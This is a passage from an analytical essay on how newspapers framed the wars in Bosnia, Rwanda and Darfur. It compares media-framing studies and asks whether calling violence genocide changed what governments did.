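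The number of articles about Rwanda did not follow the number of deaths. The eight papers printed 157 articles in the first twelve days, while Western governments were evacuating their citizens, and 92 in the next twelve, when the killing was most intense. They printed 115 in the first half of June and 155 in the second half, when French troops arrived. July had the most articles, 400, as huge numbers of refugees crossed the borders. On 10 April the *Independent on Sunday* put a report of 8,000 dead in Kigali in a corner of its front page and gave more prominence to a comedian's horse that had won the Grand National.

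Patrick sees a racial element in the difference between the papers' coverage of the two wars, but he also thinks distance and the kind of violence mattered. The camps in Bosnia reminded people of the Holocaust. In the 28 days from 1 August 1992, the eight papers printed 55 editorials on Bosnia, one more than they printed on Rwanda in all 114 days.

Patrick describes ancient hatreds as a dominant frame in coverage of Bosnia. In August 1992 a contributor to *The Guardian* wrote that most Bosnians "would love to slit each other's throats", and another commentator that year called the Balkans "full of people who enjoy killing people". As late as 1995 some writers still insisted that all parties were equally guilty. In coverage of Rwanda he found the phrases "orgy of violence" and "free-for-all", and one early report described "a three-sided tribal war" between the Presidential Guard, the army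 and followers of the RPF.

These examples show that respectable papers used such language over several years, but not how common it was, because Patrick quotes them without counting them. Some of the harshest lines about Bosnia also come from opinion columns, which are written to provoke. Patrick reports that writers who opposed intervention used the language of ancient grievances far more often than those who cautiously supported it. Belief in the hatreds may have turned some of these opponents against intervention, or they may have already opposed it and found the hatreds a convenient argument.

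### Kent and Hammond on British coverage of Bosnia

In *Humanitarian agencies, media and the war against Bosnia*, Gregory Kent studied the main British television news programmes from 1 April to 27 August 1992, when Serb forces took most of Bosnia. He identified two main frames. One presented the war as Serbian aggression. The other, which he called "Balkanist" or "moral equalisation", presented it as a quarrel between ethnic groups who shared the blame. He says every report contained elements of the second frame. He looked only briefly at newspapers, but their coverage seemed to him not very different.

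Part of Kent's evidence is what he calls false balance. Broadcasters regularly reported Serb denials next to accusations against Serbs, and passed on claims they knew or suspected to be wrong. Their sources made this worse. In April 1992 a senior official of the UN refugee agency saw four or five trucks full of bodies in Zvornik, in eastern Bosnia, but early press reports spoke of 10 to 15 dead, and the full story came out only over the next six months. On 13 August, a week after television showed the camps, the International Committee of the Red Cross accused all sides of systematic brutality and linked the camps to mass expulsions. All sides did mistreat prisoners, but Kent points out that nobody could fairly accuse the Bosnian government of expelling people on a massive scale. He thinks the refugee agency and the Red Cross were both protecting their access to people who needed aid.

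Kent's claim about every report depends on the names that journalists used for the parties. He counted labels such as "the Serbs", "the Croats" and "the Muslims" as elements of the ethnic frame. In his view, they reduced a political conflict to ethnicity and hid that the government's supporters included Serbs, Croats and Jews. In his book, he recommended "Serb Bosnians" and "Croat Bosnians" instead, to stress what the groups had in common.

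Philip Hammond objects in *When Frames Collide* that reporters could hardly have avoided these words. He says that by the same rule, an account of "the British" fighting "the Germans" would present the Second World War as an ethnic conflict. He also thinks "Serb Bosnians" would have been misleading, since most of the people it described rejected the Bosnian state and were fighting to leave it. Kent is right that "the Muslims" was a poor name for a government with supporters from every group. But if every report meets the test, it can't distinguish one kind of report from another.

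Hammond made his own count from 999 articles in four British dailies, *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Times* and the *Daily Mail*. Of these, 162 mentioned ethnic cleansing, and 116 of those attributed it to Serbs. Another 25 attributed it to Croats and 8 to Bosnian Muslims, while 13 named no perpetrator. The word genocide appeared in 41 articles, of which 37 attributed it to Serbs and none to anyone else. He concludes that the British press did not treat the parties as equally guilty.

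The two men could read the same newspapers and disagree, as an invented sentence shows: "The Serbs shelled another village yesterday in their campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Muslims." Kent's rule puts this sentence in the ethnic-war frame because it uses the terms "the Serbs", "the Muslims" and "ethnic cleansing", the last of which he thinks made the war sound like a clash of ethnic groups. The sentence also belongs in his Serbian-aggression frame. Kent deals with the overlap by arguing that reports of Serbian aggression implicitly supported the idea that the groups could not live together, so he treats a sentence that plainly accuses one side as evidence that the media blamed everybody.

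Hammond would count an article containing this sentence among the 116 that mention ethnic cleansing and name Serbs as the perpetrators. He would also note the word "campaign", which he takes as a sign that the writer saw a deliberate policy.

But suppose the sentence had read, "The Serbs and the Muslims shelled each other's villages yesterday, as their grandfathers did." Kent's rule would classify it the same way, as describing an ethnic war, this time correctly. An article built around this sentence would be in Hammond's sample of 999, but it would not affect his figures on blame, because it mentions neither ethnic cleansing nor genocide. Those figures would count only the original sentence, which accuses the Serbs.

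This limits what Hammond's numbers prove. Articles that mentioned ethnic cleansing made up about 16 percent of his sample. The other 837 may have blamed the Serbs in different words or described an old feud, and the figures do not show how many did either. Writers who used the term "ethnic cleansing" were also probably already more inclined to blame the Serbs, since American officials had introduced it to a wide audience as an accusation against them.

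But Hammond cites other evidence from the opening weeks of the war. On 13 April 1992 *The Guardian* called Bosnia an innocent victim of "Serbian malevolence". Ten days later *The Times* described the Serb offensive as "nothing less than the invasion of an independent country", and the next day *The Independent* said the Serbs had started the fighting. The papers' news pages reported that Washington and several European governments took the same view. Hammond selected these quotations, just as Patrick selected his, but they come from leading articles, which state each paper's own position. They make it hard to believe that the British press began by blaming ancient hatreds and that a few brave correspondents had to correct it.

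The studies also cover different weeks.

| Study | What it covers | Dates | Evidence about blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | British television news | 1 April to 27 August 1992 | Ethnic labels and examples of false balance |
| Hammond | 999 articles in four British dailies | About four weeks each spring from 1992 to 1994, and 31 October to 28 November 1995 | Whom articles named when they mentioned ethnic cleansing or genocide |
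| Patrick | Eight British and American papers | August 1992, February 1994, July 1995, and late August to mid-September 1995 (approximately) | Quoted examples |

Hammond and Patrick both read *The Guardian*, *The Times* and *The Independent*, but their samples do not overlap in time. Hammond's 1992 articles come from the war's first three weeks and the week before it, when governments were publicly accusing Belgrade. Many of Patrick's examples come from August 1992 and the summer of 1995, when politicians were arguing about whether to use force. Perhaps newspapers became more fatalistic once intervention was a real possibility. Testing this would require applying one rule to coverage of the whole war, which none of these studies does.

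The two accounts, Serb aggression and ancient hatreds, were also easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Hammond (2023), in *The Serbs in Western Political and Media Discourse*, says that coverage of Bosnia mentioned mutual hatred only sporadically, and that journalists often used old clichés about the Balkans to depict the Serbs in particular as backward and aggressive. In April 1992 a headline in *The Times* called them "Serb crusaders", and *The Guardian*'s correspondent wrote that Serbians saw Bosnia as the front line in a new holy war. Readers of such reports would have learned who was attacking, but much of what they read about the reasons was wrong. George Bush and John Major had likewise blamed the Serbs and age-old feuds on the same day.

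### What Kent and Hammond wanted governments to do

Kent and Hammond also disagree about the war itself. Kent considers it a genocidal war of expansion directed from Belgrade. He thinks governments should have lifted the arms embargo and bombed Serb forces in 1992, and he complains that television barely mentioned these options while discussing at length the impossibility of sending hundreds of thousands of troops. He believes British journalists could have put strong pressure on their government by using the word genocide.

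His standard for accurate coverage therefore depends partly on his own judgement of the war. He counts the absence of the word "genocide" as a serious failure, but international courts later found genocide in Bosnia only at Srebrenica, in 1995. By the courts' findings, a newspaper that reported massacres and expulsions in the summer of 1992 without calling them genocide was not wrong, though it would have been wrong to imply that every side was doing the same thing on the same scale.

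Hammond is sceptical of Western intervention and of reporters who campaigned for it. In his 2023 chapter he rejects both Serbian aggression and ancient hatreds as explanations, and argues that Western support for Croatian and Bosnian independence turned a tense situation into war. He describes the Serbs who fought as threatened minorities "on their own doorstep". Most Bosnian Serb soldiers were local, but this description leaves out Belgrade's role. The appeals judges in the Tadić case held that Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army.

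Neither study should be dismissed because of its author's politics. Another researcher with the same 999 articles could check whether 116 of them accuse Serbs of ethnic cleansing, regardless of Hammond's views on NATO. Kent's work is harder to check. Hammond quotes him as finding the aggression frame in "many but by no means all" reports, without a number, so readers cannot judge how often a viewer in 1992 heard the Serbs blamed.

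### How "ethnic cleansing" entered the papers

Kent and Hammond also disagree about "ethnic cleansing", the best-known phrase of the war. Kent thinks it replaced the word "genocide" and made the crime sound vaguer and more ethnic. He says journalists first quoted the phrase from Serb sources and then took it from UN bodies and the Red Cross, which had adopted it.

Hammond traces the spread of the phrase "ethnic cleansing" to Washington. On 14 May 1992 Margaret Tutwiler, the State Department's spokeswoman, told reporters that Serb forces had begun to remove non-Serbs in an ethnic "cleansing" operation. George Kenney, an official who wanted the United States to do more in the Balkans, had written the phrase into her briefing. In the four newspapers Hammond studied, 560 items mentioned the phrase during 1992, and all but one appeared after the briefing. The exception was a reader's letter from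 a Croatian aid organisation.

The contrast does not prove that the briefing caused the change, because newspapers soon had much more ethnic cleansing to report. The largest attacks on Muslim villages around Prijedor began later in May, and pictures of the camps came out in August. But the figure does show that British readers hardly ever met the phrase "ethnic cleansing" in these papers before an American official used it to accuse the Serbs. This weakens Kent's suggestion that the phrase served mainly to spread the blame.

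Journalists described ethnic cleansing differently depending on who carried it out. They tended to write of a "policy", "plan" or "strategy" when Serbs were responsible. For Croats and Muslims, they more often used words such as "frenzy" and "insanity", or explained the violence as revenge. In April 1993 *The Guardian* reported killings by Muslims and Croats around Vitez, in central Bosnia. It said there was no proof of "orchestrated mass killings" and described the absent Serbs as the architects of ethnic cleansing.

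The UN's Commission of Experts also found a policy behind the Serb expulsions, so the difference had a basis in fact. But the Hague tribunal later convicted the Bosnian Croat politician Dario Kordić of persecuting Muslims in the area around Vitez, as part of a campaign by Croat leaders. The newspapers had described these crimes, which were at least partly organised, as irrational ethnic violence, even while firmly blaming the Serbs for the war as a whole.

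### What reporters knew about Rwanda, and when

In an essay for the International Press Institute (2000), Alan Kuperman found that in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide, Western journalists mistook it for a civil war, reported that the violence was easing while it grew, and greatly underestimated the number of dead. For nearly two weeks they also wrote almost entirely about Kigali, where only 4 percent of Rwandans lived.

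Kuperman's examples come from some of the best newspapers in Europe and America. On 11 April *The New York Times* reported that the fighting had "diminished in intensity". Three days later *Le Monde* described a strange calm in central Kigali. *The Guardian* put the dead at about 20,000 on 16 April, and *The New York Times* repeated the figure on 18 April. Kuperman thinks the true number by then was about ten times as high. The first report of a large massacre outside the capital appeared on 16 April, three days after the killing at Musha.

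On 18 April a Belgian radio station said that reports of violence had declined because most foreigners, including the journalists, had left. *Le Monde* printed nothing about Rwanda for the next four days, and *The Guardian* printed nothing for seven. On 25 April *The New York Times* finally described "a methodical killing of Tutsi across the countryside". Karel Kovanda's cable about a clear genocide is dated the same day.

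Kuperman partly excuses the reporters. Few of them stayed, and the situation was confusing because the RPF was winning a war and killing some civilians while the government's forces were exterminating Tutsi. Experts were also slow to recognize the genocide. According to Kuperman, no human rights group raised the possibility until 19 April. The RPF had used the word "genocide" on 13 April, but reporters had reason to be wary of a claim from one of the armies.

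Newspapers had better excuses for misdescribing the violence in the countryside than in the capital. On 8 April, Kigali residents were already telling Reuters that soldiers were searching house to house for Tutsi and their political allies. These accounts did not establish genocide, but they were enough for newspapers to report that government forces were hunting civilians as well as fighting rebels. An editor could also have asked that day why so many of the victims were at home if this was a battle.

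Patrick found an estimate of perhaps 100,000 dead on page 13 of *The Washington Post*, published less than a week after the killing began. If he has dated the article correctly, at least one major paper had a figure five times the one *The Guardian* printed on 16 April and did little with it. In that case, coverage of the death toll suffered from editors' poor judgement as well as a shortage of information.

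The two men also explain the drop in coverage after the evacuation differently. Patrick thinks editors lost interest once white foreigners were safe, while Kuperman stresses that reporters had left. Either explanation would fit both the drop in late April and the rush of coverage in July, when journalists could reach the refugees in Zaire in reasonable safety and Western relief agencies were at work there. Counting articles therefore cannot separate the two explanations, and editors' memos or travel budgets would be better evidence.

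Kuperman believes that the press overcorrected after Rwanda and began to report genocide wherever rebels or activists alleged it. He cites Kosovo, where investigators had found about 2,000 bodies when he wrote in 2000, and East Timor, where they had found about 200. Later investigations found far more dead in both places, so his figures now support the argument less well. He still seems right to advise reporters who cannot reach the scene to remember that everyone supplying information may want something from the story, whether they call the violence a civil war or a genocide.

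### Newspapers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Many scholars attribute Western mistakes about Rwanda largely to prejudice. *An invisible genocide*, a review of research on American and European coverage, lists racism, a lack of interest in Africa and a shortage of pictures among the reasons reporters described a planned extermination as a "tribal war". Patrick also links the language to colonial ideas about African savagery. If Western stereotypes were the whole explanation, we would expect African newspapers to have described the genocide differently.

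Chambers and Wahutu (2024), in *African Media Portrayals of the 1994 Genocide Against the Tutsi*, examined 96 articles published between 6 April and 9 May 1994 in Kenya's *Daily Nation*, Nigeria's *Guardian* and South Africa's *Sowetan*. They looked for three frames, and an article could contain more than one. Articles with the civil war frame described two organised groups fighting, one of them to overthrow the government or secede. Articles with the ethnic frame called the violence ethnic or tribal. To count as having the genocide frame, an article had to use the word "genocide". They found the civil war frame in 60 percent of the articles, the ethnic frame in 48 percent and the genocide frame in 4 percent.

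Many African papers fill their foreign pages with stories from Western news agencies, so these results might only reflect reprinted Western stereotypes. Chambers and Wahutu therefore separated 44 articles that they attributed to African journalists from 52 by agencies and other mostly foreign writers. They report each group's use of a frame as a percentage of all 96 articles, which makes the groups hard to compare because they differ in size, but the percentages can be converted back into article counts.

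| Frame | African journalists (44 articles) | Agencies and others (52 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war | 25 (57 percent) | 33 (63 percent) |
| Ethnic conflict | 22 (50 percent) | 24 (46 percent) |
| Genocide | 1 (2 percent) | 3 (6 percent) |

African journalists and the news agencies wrote about Rwanda in much the same way. The African journalists used the ethnic frame slightly more often, but the samples are so small that the difference means little. The *Daily Nation* first printed the word genocide about Rwanda on 25 April, in an agency story. Two days later Nigeria's *Guardian* quoted the RPF's secretary-general, who complained that everybody was talking about a ceasefire and that genocide had become "a secondary issue". The *Sowetan* did not use the word until 1 July.

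The study has limits. More than three quarters of the articles come from one Kenyan newspaper, and a handful come from South Africa, which was preparing for its first democratic election. All three papers published in English, while Rwanda's main foreign language was French. Chambers and Wahutu assumed that the papers' own staff wrote the sixteen articles without bylines. If some were rewritten agency copy, the African group is less independent of the agencies than it appears. African journalists also read the agencies' reports every day and could have picked up their language without copying a story.

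Even so, stereotypes held only in the West can't fully explain this. A simpler explanation is that there was a civil war. Its armies had names, commanders and a recent peace agreement, and Kenyan and Nigerian diplomats had taken part in the negotiations at Arusha. Genocide was harder to report because it required evidence of intent, and journalists worried about the legal definition. The Rwandan government also had good reason to encourage the civil-war account, which made the violence look like an internal matter. Chambers and Wahutu compared the newspapers with 21 broadcasts by RTLM, the station that urged on the killers, and found that RTLM also often presented the killing as defence of the country in a war.

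The same word may also have meant different things to different readers. In Kenya and Nigeria ethnicity was an ordinary part of domestic politics, and writers there used it to discuss colonial borders and the struggle for power after independence. A *Daily Nation* article in 1994 argued that judging all of Africa by Rwanda would be as unfair as condemning Europe forever because of the Holocaust and the war in Yugoslavia. That argument is very different from calling Rwandans savages, but the coding puts both under ethnic conflict. Prejudice may well explain the contempt in some Western articles, and perhaps how few articles there were, better than it explains why reporters saw a civil war.

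### Whether the coverage moved governments

All these studies examine what journalists published, so none can show by itself what readers believed or what ministers did as a result. Two studies of American newspapers still discuss the effect on policy over Bosnia, and they lean toward different conclusions.

In *Recognition of Genocide in Bosnia*, Fein, Ezell and Spirer (2011) analysed coverage in nine leading American newspapers. Most articles fitted what they call moral obligation and rational choice models, which suggests that the newspapers were largely debating what outsiders owed the victims and what they stood to lose by acting. This is different from telling readers that nothing could be done. Fein and her colleagues think the press reflected existing perceptions of the genocide instead of shaping them, and they attribute the failure to stop it to a lack of political will.

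Auerbach and Bloch-Elkon, in *Media framing and foreign policy* (2005), compared *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* with the American government's statements from 1992 to 1995. Both papers criticised the government's policy, the *Post* much more strongly. The *Post* wrote mainly about human suffering, and the *Times* about security and world order. Auerbach and Bloch-Elkon suggest that the papers "may have pushed" the Clinton administration towards a more active policy by showing which American interests and values were at stake.

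It is uncertain whether this criticism affected policy. Clinton's officials read both papers, and the criticism could have made inaction more embarrassing. But lift and strike had collapsed in May 1993, and sustained bombing did not begin for more than two years. The papers might have helped keep attention on the issue in the meantime and, if so, influenced policy very slowly.

Hammond doubts that news frames drive foreign policy and gives an example of officials influencing newspapers instead. British newspapers used the word "genocide" about Darfur more often after American officials had adopted it.

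In *The Responsibility to Report*, the closing chapter of a book on the media and the Rwandan genocide, the journalist Allan Thompson draws on research by Piers Robinson to give a more limited account of how coverage influences governments. Critical and sympathetic coverage is most likely to influence governments that have not yet decided what to do, and has much less effect once they have decided. Thompson also reports Roméo Dallaire's view that coverage of Rwanda gained enough momentum to move leaders only in July, when journalists arrived in large numbers at the refugee camps in Zaire. Patrick's figures fit that timing. But the refugees needed water, food and medicine, which governments could supply without fighting the army that was carrying out the massacres, so the relief operation doesn't show that the same coverage in April would have brought soldiers.

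The strength of the response in Bosnia did not closely follow the amount of coverage. August 1992 produced the most news articles of the four periods Patrick studied, 857 in 28 days, and the most editorials, comment pieces and letters. Governments responded by authorising armed escorts for aid. The fall of Srebrenica in July 1995 received less coverage, but NATO began its bombing campaign the following month. By then UN troops were less exposed and governments had more to lose by staying out.

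Events that received heavy newspaper coverage could also change policy directly. The shell that hit a Sarajevo market on 28 August 1995 was front-page news, and NATO aircraft attacked the Bosnian Serbs two days later. Ministers did not need newspapers to learn about the shell, because UN officers in the city examined the crater.

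## Darfur and Sudan: what followed when officials said genocide

On 9 September 2004 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that genocide had taken place in Darfur, a region of western Sudan, and might still be going on. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *United States Declares Genocide in Darfur*, no American government had previously used the word about an ongoing crisis. If milder descriptions held governments back in the 1990s, this one should have led them to do more, so Darfur is close to a test of that explanation.

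### From tribal feuds to genocide

The war began in early 2003, when two rebel groups took up arms over Darfur's small share of Sudan's power and wealth. The government in Khartoum responded with its army and with the Janjaweed, militias drawn mainly from camel-herding Arab groups. According to *Darfur and the failure of the responsibility to protect*, by the Sudan specialist Alex de Waal (2007), the government let the militias pursue their own claims to land without fear of punishment in return for putting down the rebellion. Soldiers and militiamen burned the villages of the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa, the non-Arab peoples who gave the rebels most of their support. Probably more than 200,000 people died, most of them from hunger and disease after losing their homes and livelihoods.

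The Sudanese government blamed the violence in Darfur on bandits and tribal feuds, and for most of 2003 few foreigners investigated further. Newspapers neglected the war at first. Savelsberg (2015) found in *Patterns of Reporting* that coverage peaked after Kofi Annan compared Darfur with Rwanda in April 2004, on the tenth anniversary of the Rwandan genocide. In July, the US Congress declared that the Sudanese government was committing genocide. According to the Pulitzer Center, Congress had already made that charge in 1999 over the government's war in the south.

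The State Department sent interviewers to refugee camps in Chad in the summer of 2004. Powell's testimony, *The Crisis in Darfur* (2004), gives the results from 1,136 refugees. Three quarters said that government soldiers had taken part in the attacks, and many described repeated raids that left their villages in ruins. Powell added that the Sudanese government had obstructed food, water and medicine and ignored several warnings to stop. He inferred from this conduct an intent to destroy the victims' groups at least in part.

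Powell kept the older description even as he called the violence genocide. In the same testimony, he traced it to "traditional conflicts between Arab nomadic herders and African farmers", complained that the rebels had broken a ceasefire, and recommended a political settlement between the two sides. He also told the senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination". He said they could call it civil war, ethnic cleansing, genocide or none of these, because people in Darfur needed help whichever word they chose. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Washington had few sanctions left to add and that there was no prospect of sending American troops.

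Powell was right about the law, since the Genocide Convention does not oblige a state to send soldiers. His position is also defensible because a government already doing all it reasonably could would have no reason to do more after calling the violence genocide. But it is just as likely that the administration felt free to say genocide because it had already decided that nothing would follow. American officials had avoided the word in 1994 partly because they feared what it would commit them to, but Powell's testimony suggests that it would have committed them to less than they thought.

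### The UN commission's different answer

Powell asked the UN to investigate, and in October Annan appointed a five-member commission. Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria's president and then chair of the African Union, had already told reporters in September that genocide required a definite government plan to wipe out a people. In Darfur he saw a rebellion, and a government that had armed one group to stop it.

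Annan sent the United Nations' *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur to the Secretary-General* (2005) to the Security Council on 31 January. The commissioners found that government forces and militias had attacked civilians deliberately, on a wide scale and out of proportion to any threat from the rebels. They said these attacks might amount to crimes against humanity, and they thought the rebels might be guilty of war crimes. They gave Annan a sealed list of 51 suspects, including Sudanese officials, militiamen, rebels and some foreign officers.

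But the commission did not find a government policy of genocide. It concluded that the people who planned the attacks wanted to drive villagers from their homes "primarily for purposes of counter-insurgency warfare". The commission left open whether certain individuals had acted with genocidal intent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Report Says Darfur Violence Is Not Genocide*. It also hesitated over whether the victims counted as a protected group, because they shared so much with their attackers. After what the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes as lengthy analysis, it decided that they did.

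Powell and the commission therefore agreed about most of what had happened but disagreed about why. The International Court of Justice later faced the same difficulty over Bosnia. The distinction between expelling a group and destroying it seems less clear in Darfur, because anyone who burns people's grain and then blocks relief can expect many of them to die, whatever the original aim. A critic in the Sudan Tribune's *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur (1)* called the commission's reasoning "dismayingly incompetent and tendentious".

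De Waal takes a position between the two. In his other 2007 essay, *Reflections on the Difficulties of Defining Darfur's Crisis as Genocide*, he accepts that the crimes fit the Convention if "intent" requires only that the violence was deliberate and purposeful. But he sees no attempt to kill every member of a group, as there was in Rwanda. Members of the groups under attack lived in peace in Sudan's cities and held posts in its government and army. Khartoum's concern, he writes, was "to kill enough of them to keep them down".

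In July 1985, well before the war in Darfur, a Sudanese government short of money and unsure of its officers began arming Arab militias against the Dinka, whom it suspected of supporting southern rebels. The government did not pay the militiamen but let them keep whatever they seized, including women and children. It gave them vague orders and did not ask for reports. De Waal counts at least five campaigns before Darfur that qualify as genocide equally well, and on the same reading he would find it hard to avoid calling several brutal wars in Ethiopia, Uganda, Somalia and Congo genocide too. If he is right, the nature of the violence cannot explain why an American secretary of state used the word for Darfur in 2004 but for none of the others.

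### What governments did, and when

Some of the measures that people associate with the genocide finding came before it. By 2 September 2004 the United States had already provided $211 million in aid, more than half of it food. The main diplomatic and military steps were these:

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | A ceasefire, which African Union monitors then observed | 125 monitors and 305 soldiers by September; later about 7,000 people |
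| July 2004 | The Security Council gives Khartoum 30 days to disarm the Janjaweed | Khartoum did not comply, and the Council did not enforce the deadline |
| September 2004 | Powell's finding; the Council asks for an inquiry and threatens oil sanctions | The commission reported in January 2005; the Council never sanctioned Sudan's oil |
| March 2005 | The Council refers Darfur to the International Criminal Court and allows sanctions on individuals | Sanctions on four people in 2006; the first conviction in 2025 |
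| August 2006 | The Council approves 17,300 UN troops and invites Sudan's consent | Sudan refused |
| May 2007 | Washington tightens its own sanctions | The war continued |
| July 2007 | The Council approves a joint UN and African Union force, with Sudan's consent | The force took over at the end of 2007 and stayed until the end of 2020 |

The activists who had campaigned for the word "genocide" expected it to commit the United States to act, above all by military force. By that standard it failed, since no Western army entered Darfur and almost three years passed between Powell's testimony and a UN resolution authorizing troops that Sudan would accept.

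Sanctions were weaker than advocates hoped, and calling the violence genocide did little to change other governments' interests. Sudan was producing about 320,000 barrels of oil a day, and its main customers, China and Pakistan, were expected to oppose any penalty on it, according to PBS NewsHour's *Powell Declares Killing in Darfur 'Genocide'* (2004). Public pressure did contribute to the American sanctions of 2007, which Democracy Now! reported were seen as a victory for the Save Darfur Coalition, the main American campaign. Meanwhile, aid groups in Sudan complained that the no-fly zone the coalition called for could ground their relief flights.

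The word "genocide" had its clearest effect at the International Criminal Court. Powell's finding led to the commission, which recommended that the Security Council refer Darfur to the court. The Council did so, although the Bush administration disliked the court and abstained. The commission's report had declined to call the crimes genocide, but it insisted that crimes against humanity and war crimes might be "no less serious and heinous" (quoted in UN News' *UN commission finds Sudanese Government responsible for crimes in Darfur*). The Council evidently did not need a finding of genocide to make the referral.

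Justice was still slow. The court issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in 2009 and added genocide to the charges in 2010, but Sudan did not hand him over, even after his own generals overthrew him in 2019. In October 2025 the judges convicted a Janjaweed leader, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed in 2003 and 2004. Savelsberg heard of an earlier effect. In an article for OpenGlobalRights, he writes that a journalist told him rebels and militiamen who used to show reporters their child soldiers and the bodies of their victims had become more careful about doing so. They may have been committing fewer crimes or just hiding them better.

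The peacekeeping force is the hardest measure to judge. Washington began pressing for a UN force in the early summer of 2005, and tens of thousands of people rallied for one in 2006. But the total of about 20,000 troops and police came from a plan to supervise a peace agreement that was signed in May 2006 and never carried out, not from an estimate of what it would take to fight the Janjaweed or protect civilians against the government's wishes. De Waal believed such a mission would need a much larger force and would probably fail anyway. One military analyst suggested 40,000 to 50,000 troops but didn't explain how he got that number.

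Other circumstances could have cancelled out any effect of the word "genocide". The American army was busy in Iraq and Afghanistan, diplomats were reluctant to endanger a nearly finished peace deal between Khartoum and the southern rebels, and much of the heaviest violence was over before Powell spoke. Darfur therefore shows that an accurate and very strong description from the most powerful government in the world was not enough to bring troops, but it does not show that descriptions never matter.

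Savelsberg and his colleagues analysed 3,387 news reports and opinion pieces from eight Western countries. They found that journalists used a human rights and crime frame more than a civil war or humanitarian one, particularly after the commission's report and the court's charges against Bashir. American papers used the word genocide most. German papers readily described the violence as criminal but seldom as genocide, because their writers were wary of comparisons with the Holocaust. Irish papers, in a country with a strong tradition of famine relief, were reluctant to use either description. Although coverage of Darfur came much closer to what critics of the Bosnia coverage had asked for, no government sent an army.

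### Whether the word or the wish came first

De Waal also writes that the State Department began its investigation under pressure from Congress and from advocacy groups, who believed that calling the situation genocide would commit the United States to action. In his account, the wish to intervene helped produce the label at least as much as the reverse. Philip Hammond suspected the same of reporters in Bosnia.

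This doesn't make the finding insincere. De Waal considers the refugee survey sound, and activists who thought they were watching another Rwanda had good reason to use the strongest word they knew. He also doubts that the movement would have grown so large without the word "genocide". He thinks the word did harm later, because it is difficult to argue for a compromise with a government once people have labelled it genocidal.

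In 1995 de Waal and his colleagues at African Rights, a small human rights group, reported on the Sudanese government's campaign against the Nuba people of central Sudan under the title *Facing Genocide*. They had hesitated to use the word "genocide", and de Waal later thought they had been right to worry. Killings and rapes fell at first, once outsiders were watching, though government death squads later murdered two of the group's staff. But he thinks the Nuba lost out in the longer run, because their supporters abroad treated Nuba leaders who wanted to live with their Arab neighbours as friends of Khartoum, and the Nuba went into the final peace negotiations poorly prepared. The case suggests that exposure can restrain a government that cares about its reputation, even without military intervention, though it is only one case and de Waal was assessing his own work.

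De Waal also thinks the clamour for UN troops damaged the peace talks at Abuja, Nigeria, where he advised the African Union's mediators. By his account, foreign governments made sending UN troops their first aim, treated the peace agreement as a means of getting them in, and rushed the talks to meet a deadline. Abdel Wahid al-Nur, who led one of the main rebel factions, demanded an intervention like NATO's in Bosnia or Kosovo. He refused to sign the agreement of May 2006, though de Waal says the demand may not have been the decisive reason. The African Union's soldiers learned that they were considered second best and would soon be leaving, and at times they went unpaid.

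A mediator is likely to blame people who drew attention away from his talks, but the promise of a rescue that nobody was ready to carry out could still have hardened the rebels' position. It also alarmed a government that already suspected Washington of trying to overthrow it.

### Mamdani's objection

The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani (2007) asked in *The Politics of Naming*, an essay for the London Review of Books, why Americans called the violence in Darfur genocide and the violence in Iraq insurgency. He estimated that the death tolls were similar, and in both places the killers were mostly paramilitaries with ties to an official army. He argued that Americans saw the violence in Iraq as political but not the violence in Darfur. They saw Darfur as a place where evil Arabs attacked innocent Africans, and where the only remedy was for outsiders to come and stop the attackers.

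Mamdani thought that describing the violence in Darfur as genocide left out most of what mattered. The region's nomads and farmers had once shared land in the dry season, but drought from the late 1970s led them to fight over it. Darfur's rebels wanted a share of the power that a small elite from the Nile valley had kept for itself. The word "Arab" was also ambiguous. It could mean an uncouth nomad, anyone whose first language was Arabic, or a member of that Nile valley elite, who looked down on the nomads fighting for it. Mamdani argued that to end the war, the parties would have to share power in Khartoum and land in Darfur, and that foreign troops would not bring this about.

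Mamdani was particularly hard on Nicholas Kristof, a *New York Times* columnist who called the killing ethnic cleansing on 24 March 2004 and genocide three days later. By Mamdani's tally, Kristof projected 320,000 deaths for 2004, then gave a range of 70,000 to 220,000 in February 2005, "nearly 400,000" that May, and 300,000 a year later. The figures mixed forecasts with counts, and only some included deaths from disease, but readers had no way of telling why they changed.

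Replies came quickly, many of them in the magazine's letters pages. Gérard Prunier, a historian of the region, wrote that nobody had proof of a plan for the Armenian or Rwandan genocides either, so the lack of proof in Darfur settled little. The Rwanda tribunal's verdict on Théoneste Bagosora partly bore him out the following year. Another correspondent pointed out that "civil war" suggests some parity between the sides, whereas only Khartoum had aircraft. A third compared the argument to one made about Bosnia, that outsiders should reserve judgement because there were perpetrators on both sides. David Rubenstein, the director of the Save Darfur Coalition, said that his group avoided the labels "Arab" and "African" and wanted both peace talks and protection for civilians.

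Howard-Hassmann (2007), in *Politics of Naming and Politics of Responsibility*, agreed with Mamdani that the war was complex and that labelling was selective, but argued that African leaders' decisions have terrible consequences whatever outsiders call them. Pambazuka News' *The politics of apologetics* similarly argued that competition over land does not have to end in war or genocide, and that whether it does depends on how people handle it.

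Mamdani's case is strongest against the campaign's simplifications. Rubenstein may have avoided describing the conflict as Arabs against Africans, but Powell described it that way in the testimony where he announced the genocide finding. Hammond observes in *When Frames Collide* that American newspapers wrote of genocide in Darfur while implying that conflict arose naturally from ethnic or racial differences.

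Mamdani is much less convincing when he treats "civil war" and "genocide" as competing labels. Martin Shaw, a sociologist, replied that the two terms often describe the same conflict, and that a government fighting a rebellion can adopt a genocidal policy to win. It is fair to accuse Washington of hypocrisy for using the word "genocide" for an enemy and not for its allies in Congo, but that has no bearing on what happened in the villages of Darfur. Mamdani himself agreed that the Janjaweed had committed the worst of the violence there.

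### Two generals since April 2023

On 15 April 2023 fighting broke out in Khartoum between Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Bashir's government had created the RSF in 2013, largely out of the Janjaweed. The two commanders had seized power together in October 2021, then quarrelled over how and when the RSF would merge into the army. Journalists and diplomats soon described the war as a power struggle between two generals.

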